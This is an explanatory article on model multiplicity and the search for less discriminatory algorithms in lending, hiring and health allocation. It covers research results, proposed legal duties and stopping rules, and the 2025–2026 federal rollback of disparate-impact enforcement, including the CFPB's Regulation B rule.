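Laufer and colleagues show why it is not enough to define a less discriminatory algorithm as a model that does at least as well on the existing data and has a smaller gap. For example, a plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap among the new applicants, but it is useless for lending. Such a rule exists whenever no two applicants are identical.

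No court would accept that rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbor model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case, also gets every case in its training data right. Developers normally guard against this by testing models on held-out data. In a lawsuit, no data is held out because the parties have already seen all of it. Outcomes for new applicants do not solve the problem either, because loans take years to repay and nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

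Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly smaller selection-rate gap. For two models of the same type, results measured on representative data are usually enough to support that projection. If a plaintiff offers a complex neural network to replace a simple regression, a court would also have to ask whether the network had merely memorized the data.

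The choice of data also matters. Suppose that two models look equally good during development, the firm picks one, and data from later applicants shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. Because the firm could not have known this, Laufer and colleagues would judge its past conduct using only the data it had before deployment. The later data should also count when deciding which model to use from now on. They leave it to courts to resolve this tension.

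### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues also tested a very simple search on two public datasets, comparing men with women. Adult contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. German Credit contains 1,000 loan records. The researchers trained many versions of each model, changing only the sample of training records or the random seed. They then drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of held-out data, and measured it on another. The table gives the average difference between the chosen model and all 100, over 2,000 repeats. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

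| Model | What varied | Adult: gap | Adult: utility | German Credit: gap | German Credit: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −0.045* | −0.011 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −0.017* | −0.019* | −0.014 | −0.006 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.006* | +0.013* | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −0.010* | +0.012* | −0.006 | +0.003 |

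On Adult, every search narrowed the gap, by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, gained utility as well, but its gap, initially the widest, fell by at most one point. Logistic regression lost utility. On German Credit, no reduction was significant, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the small sample and an already tiny gap. The model chosen there was the best of the 100 on the final test at most 1.75 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a random guess. On Adult, the figure ranged from 30 to 73 percent. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap.

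These searches could only choose among models that nobody had designed to have a small gap. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) compares random choice with a deliberate search. It treats every possible assignment of yes-or-no predictions as a model and calculates accuracy from each person's estimated probability of the outcome, so memorizing results cannot make a model look more accurate. If a person's probability is *p*, changing the best prediction reduces the number of correct predictions by |2*p* − 1| on average. This is 0.1 for someone with a 55 percent chance of repaying and 0.9 for someone with a 95 percent chance. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change the predictions for borderline people, rejecting some from the group with the higher selection rate and approving some from the other. A computer can find the exact best solution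 quickly by sorting people by certainty. This is consistent with the hardness result because the method can change one person's prediction at a time instead of having to treat everyone of the same type alike.

The deliberate search removed the gap on German Credit and on a health dataset that compared people over and under 60, lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point on each. On Adult, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points. Models drawn at random from those of similar accuracy had much larger gaps. On German Credit, though, choosing the best of 40 random draws could cut the gap by 46 percent if the lender tolerated a 2-point loss of accuracy.

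These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates of what developers would achieve. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may never produce some of their models, and their search uses group membership directly, which raises the problem of disparate treatment. When the gap disappeared on German Credit, the search had changed the predictions of 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men, compared with 6.2 and 5.1 percent for random models of similar accuracy. Dai and colleagues consider this unequal exposure to inconsistent predictions. The disparity seems mild, since the search makes only changes that narrow the gap, so the affected women should be moving from rejection to approval.

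In an older study, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested models they had developed for four programs with limited places: mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for classroom crowdfunding projects. They compared recall, which is the share of people in need whom a program reaches, or one minus the false negative rate. Before any adjustment, recall for white people in the Kansas program was about 50 percent higher than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250 percent. They then set a separate cutoff for each group to equalize recall in one period, and applied those cutoffs in the next. Recall became much more equal, while positive predictive value changed by no more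 than 1 percentage point.

This is stronger evidence than a search that relies on unlearnable models provides, but it concerns recall, not the selection-rate gap. The method also depends on treating groups differently. In an initial test on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest of them would still have left one.

A lender can also search across types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five types on US mortgage records from 2021. The gap in false positive rates between white and Black applicants was 4 percentage points for a nearest-neighbor model and 43 points for a random forest. But the random forest had the smallest gap in positive predictive value, 3 points compared with 19 for the nearest-neighbor model, so the better choice depends on the measure. The models predicted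 whether lenders had approved past applications, not whether borrowers repaid.

Some US lenders already search for less discriminatory models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around the industry and found that lenders search in widely different ways. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats how long a search should continue as a question of when to stop training new models.

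### When places are limited

Many decisions involve a fixed number of places, such as job openings or spots in a clinic. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are many equally good ways to fill those places. If 25 applicants are qualified for ten jobs, an employer can choose ten of them in more than 3 million ways. They call this allocation multiplicity, and they ask how much of this variety a set of equally good models provides.

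They used hospital records to simulate choosing among 1,000 patients for a care program. In one version, the program had places for a quarter of the patients, and 32 percent qualified by having at least two chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers generated nearly equally good models in four ways, for example by changing the features or the training records, and gave the places to the patients with the highest scores. They measured discrimination by dividing the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The lowest ratio from each method was between 1.12 and 1.19. Another selection with the same share of qualified patients had a ratio of 0.86.

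The models also tended to choose the same people. Any two selections gave a patient the same result about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent across all equally good selections. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 percent of qualified patients were not selected by any of the models. This weakens the hope that people rejected by one model will be accepted by another.

The selection with a ratio of 0.86 relied on knowing who would become ill, so part of the models' shortfall reflects the limits of prediction. But Jain and colleagues also found that all the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, and choosing among these models cannot remove a bias they all share.

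Jain and colleagues suggest adding some randomness near the cutoff. They gave three-quarters of the places to the highest-scoring patients and assigned the rest by weighted lottery among the patients just below them. When half of all patients could get a place, this produced lower ratios and more varied selections than any of the four methods, while the share of selected patients who qualified fell by up to about 2 percentage points. When only a quarter could get a place, the results were mixed, and in one version two of the four methods produced a lower ratio than the lottery.

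## What disparate-impact law can ask of model developers

If equally accurate models with smaller gaps often exist, someone still has to find them. US courts have usually left that job to the person who sues. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argued that it belongs to the companies that build and use the models, at least for decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Their argument has four parts:

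1. When a model selects groups at different rates, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists.
2. Developers are better placed than anyone else to find it.
3. If a company could have avoided a gap at reasonable cost, the gap is not necessary to its business.
4. A company that defends its model as a business necessity should therefore have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one.

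They do not ask companies to find the least discriminatory model of all, which may be impossible.

The claim that a better model almost always exists is the least secure of the four, because the improvement may be tiny or hard to achieve with real data. Laufer and colleagues found no significant improvement on the German Credit records, and Black and colleagues accept that nobody can promise a large one. The claim is a good reason to make companies search for a better model, but not to assume that they missed one.

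The case for having developers search for less discriminatory alternatives is stronger than the case for leaving the search to plaintiffs. Developers already train and compare many models, so checking the selection-rate gap of each adds little work. A plaintiff would need a lot of computing time, as well as the model, the training data and a record of the design choices, which companies resist handing over.

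Black and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Upstart, a company that uses machine learning and data on borrowers' education to assess consumer loans. In December 2020 Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to appoint an independent monitor, who found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features and adjusted its training settings. One alternative significantly narrowed the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, and its performance was within the normal uncertainty of the original's. Upstart rejected it as too inaccurate. The search had taken almost two years, even with the company's cooperation, and by then Upstart had already replaced the model. (Two of the paper's authors had advised one of the advocacy groups.)

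### From the third step to the second

Under the traditional three-step test, courts consider less discriminatory alternatives only at the last step. Black and colleagues would have courts consider them at the second step too, where the defendant must show business necessity. In a shorter version of the paper, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they propose that courts ask what reasonable steps the defendant took to discover an alternative, instead of whether the plaintiff can offer one.

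Suppose a rejected applicant sues a lender and shows that its model approves fewer Black applicants. The lender would have to show that the model serves a legitimate need, such as predicting repayment, and produce records of its search for alternatives. The applicant could reply that the lender skipped easy and obvious checks. Even if the court found the search reasonable, the applicant could still win at the third step by identifying a workable model that the lender overlooked.

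The word "necessity" in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives this proposal some support. The statute requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "consistent with business necessity." A model is hard to call necessary if a modest search would have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity between groups.

Some courts have reasoned this way. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that there was no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial impact, and three other appeals courts soon followed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the third step, in which the plaintiff can offer an alternative, but did not decide whether employers still had to rule alternatives out. Federal guidelines from 1978 tell employers to make "a reasonable effort" to learn of alternatives when they validate a hiring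 test. In 1991 Congress put the burden of showing an alternative on plaintiffs. In 1993, however, an appeals court ruled against a pizza company whose ban on beards excluded a disproportionate number of Black men, because the company could easily have made an exception for men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult.

Legal support for a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms is weaker outside employment. In its 2013 regulation, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) required plaintiffs to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. Official commentary on lending suggested the same burden. Black and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would probably have to change the housing rules and clarify the lending ones, and that no court had yet ruled on such a duty.

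Scherer, King and Mrkonich drew a different lesson from model multiplicity in a 2019 article. They thought it unfair to penalize an employer for failing to use a model it did not know about, so they would hold it liable for past conduct only if it had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative. A court could still order the employer to change its model. But this rule would let an employer avoid liability for past conduct by never looking for alternatives. Black and colleagues' proposal would accept ignorance as a defense only if the company had made a reasonable search.

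What counts as reasonable would depend on the cost of each measure, the industry's best practices and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, a company would need ways to:

- collect or infer people's race, sex and other protected traits
- test for gaps before and after deployment
- search for alternatives and record why it stopped
- decide when to adopt one

The first of these is awkward for lenders because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race, except for mortgages and some business loans. A company could not defend a model by citing the money it had already spent on it.

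The parties would also have to agree on what counts as equal performance. The Upstart exercise broke down over this question. Some courts have required alternatives to be "equally effective", and others only "comparably" effective. A company that insists on a very narrow performance margin can reject almost any alternative, so Black and colleagues would require it to justify the margin.

### When a search can stop

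Critics of the proposal object that there is always one more model to try. FairPlay, a company that tests lenders' models, reported finding no suitable alternative in 100 searches but several in 300. A lender that stopped at 100 might have thought it had searched enough.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues offer a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, in the version of May 2026. The developer retrains a model repeatedly, much as Laufer and colleagues did, and keeps the acceptable version with the smallest gap. It should continue as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth the cost of training another model. The developer cannot know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit:

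(smallest gap so far) × (highest plausible chance that the next model beats it)

The first factor is there because the next model cannot do better than remove the gap entirely. After *t* models, the second factor is

1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong at some point in the search. With δ at 5 percent, the chance is at most 7.4 percent after 100 models and 1 percent after 1,000. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the next model would therefore narrow it by no more than 0.74 points on average after 100 models, or 0.1 points after 1,000. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so nobody has to fix the length of the search in advance. When test data are limited, it also depends on an assumption about how measurement error changes during the search.

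Hays and colleagues tested the rule on census records of income and employment and on mortgage applications, comparing white people with everyone else. For each dataset and type of model, they repeatedly drew 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on parts of them. The selection-rate gap often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

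The rule often continued for tens of models after the point where a fully informed developer would have stopped, and for longer on the mortgage data. To certify that the next model would narrow a 10-point gap by less than 0.05 points, a developer would need to train about 2,100 models. Training them would cost less than ten cents at the rates Hays and colleagues estimate for their small models, but large models cost far more.

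They warn that their results may not carry over to industry. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records and richer credit histories than the public datasets contain. With that much data, they should gain less from retraining. The rule also covers only one training procedure, so a developer who has exhausted it may still find a better model by changing the features or the outcome that the model predicts. The rule does at least answer the complaint that a search has no end. The developer must still decide how much a smaller gap is worth, but a court could calculate an upper limit on the cost that would explain the developer's decision to stop, and ask whether that was reasonable.

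### Results that look better than they are

A long search can also make a model look less discriminatory than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the test samples are small enough that each measurement is typically off by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured gap will be about 5 points. A company that chose that model could report that it had halved the disparity, even though the true gap was still 10 points.

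Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall named this "D-hacking" in a 2024 paper, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. It can happen without intent to deceive. The usual remedy, which Black and colleagues also recommend, is to measure the chosen model's gap again on fresh held-out data. A court would also need to know how many models the company tried and how it tested them, since the best result means little without that record.

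### Whether the search is itself discrimination

A more basic objection is that a company commits disparate treatment if it chooses a model because of its effects on racial groups. Critics can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone due for promotion was white. They can also cite the 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

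Black and colleagues reply, using co-author Pauline Kim's argument, that no applicant is entitled to a particular model. The New Haven firefighters, by contrast, had studied for a particular exam and could reasonably expect the city to honor the results. The Court in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider racial fairness while designing a test. In the admissions cases, the Court objected that race decided the outcome for some individual applicants. A developer who compares finished models uses race to measure their effects, but the chosen model need not take anyone's race as an input.

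This is persuasive for a search that retrains models and compares their gaps, but much less so for methods that treat people differently by group. Black and colleagues accept that explicit racial quotas are illegal and that some newer techniques are legally uncertain. The separate cutoffs that Rodolfa and colleagues used would be much harder to defend. The legally safer methods may also be less effective. On the Adult data, retraining only narrowed the gap, while the search by Dai and colleagues, which used group membership, could in theory remove it.

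### What an outsider could prove

If courts leave the whole burden on plaintiffs, plaintiffs will need an easier way to meet it. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that plaintiffs show, without building one, that a better model could exist. They use the performance-fairness frontier, which is the best performance that any model of a given size can reach at each selection-rate gap. If the disputed model is far from the frontier, the company could have narrowed the gap without losing performance.

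Tracing the frontier directly would require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for its approximate shape. With it, a plaintiff can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and extrapolate to the size of the disputed model. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the company trained it on. The company would have to supply most of this, but it could keep the model itself secret.

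So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data and for one measure of performance. Judges have also rejected alternatives they considered hypothetical or speculative, and a defendant could argue that a point on an extrapolated curve is both. For now, the method seems more useful for persuading a judge to order further disclosure than for winning a case outright.

### The federal retreat

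When Black and colleagues wrote, regulators were moving toward a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had called rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management," and the agency had told lenders to consider a range of such models. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible."

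The CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, on April 22, 2026. The agency now interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, as not allowing disparate-impact claims. It deleted the "effects test" from its regulation, along with the commentary on legitimate business need and less disparate means that Black and colleagues had cited for the lending part of their argument. The rule took effect on July 21.

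The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action as well as the motive, and the agency found no such language in the Act. It also feared that the threat of liability would push lenders to consider race when setting their policies and discourage them from trying new methods. It argued, too, that its interpretation avoids doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional.

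Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics argued that the Act's wording does support disparate-impact claims and that these claims matter more as lenders adopt complex AI models, whose biases may be unintended. They also pointed to the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center wrote that the rule "guts CFPB fair lending enforcement."

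The history is unusually clear, but the Supreme Court now gives most weight to a law's text, which favors the CFPB. The agency also stated that no court had specifically decided the question, though Black and colleagues listed several lower-court decisions that had permitted disparate-impact claims or assumed they were valid. Judges do not have to accept the agency's interpretation, and in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) the law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether they would. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicted that consumer groups would sue promptly.

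Other agencies have retreated too. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left workers to sue on their own. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs. In 2026 the department concluded that the employment rules on disparate impact are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger reported. Black and colleagues had treated that possibility as speculative two years earlier.

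### What remains

Workers can still sue over a hiring model if agencies stop enforcing disparate-impact law, because Congress wrote disparate impact and the "alternative employment practice" into Title VII itself. Only Congress or the courts can end that right, by changing the law or striking it down. The argument for a duty to search for alternatives also has the most support in past cases under Title VII.

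The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD has repeatedly revised its regulation on how to prove them, but it cannot overrule the Court. The Act covers mortgages, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim despite the CFPB's rule. The rule matters most for credit unrelated to housing, such as credit cards, car loans and the personal loans that Upstart's model assesses.

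New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence when someone brings a discrimination claim over an automated hiring tool. This comes closer to what Black and colleagues wanted, though the regulations do not require employers to search for less discriminatory models.
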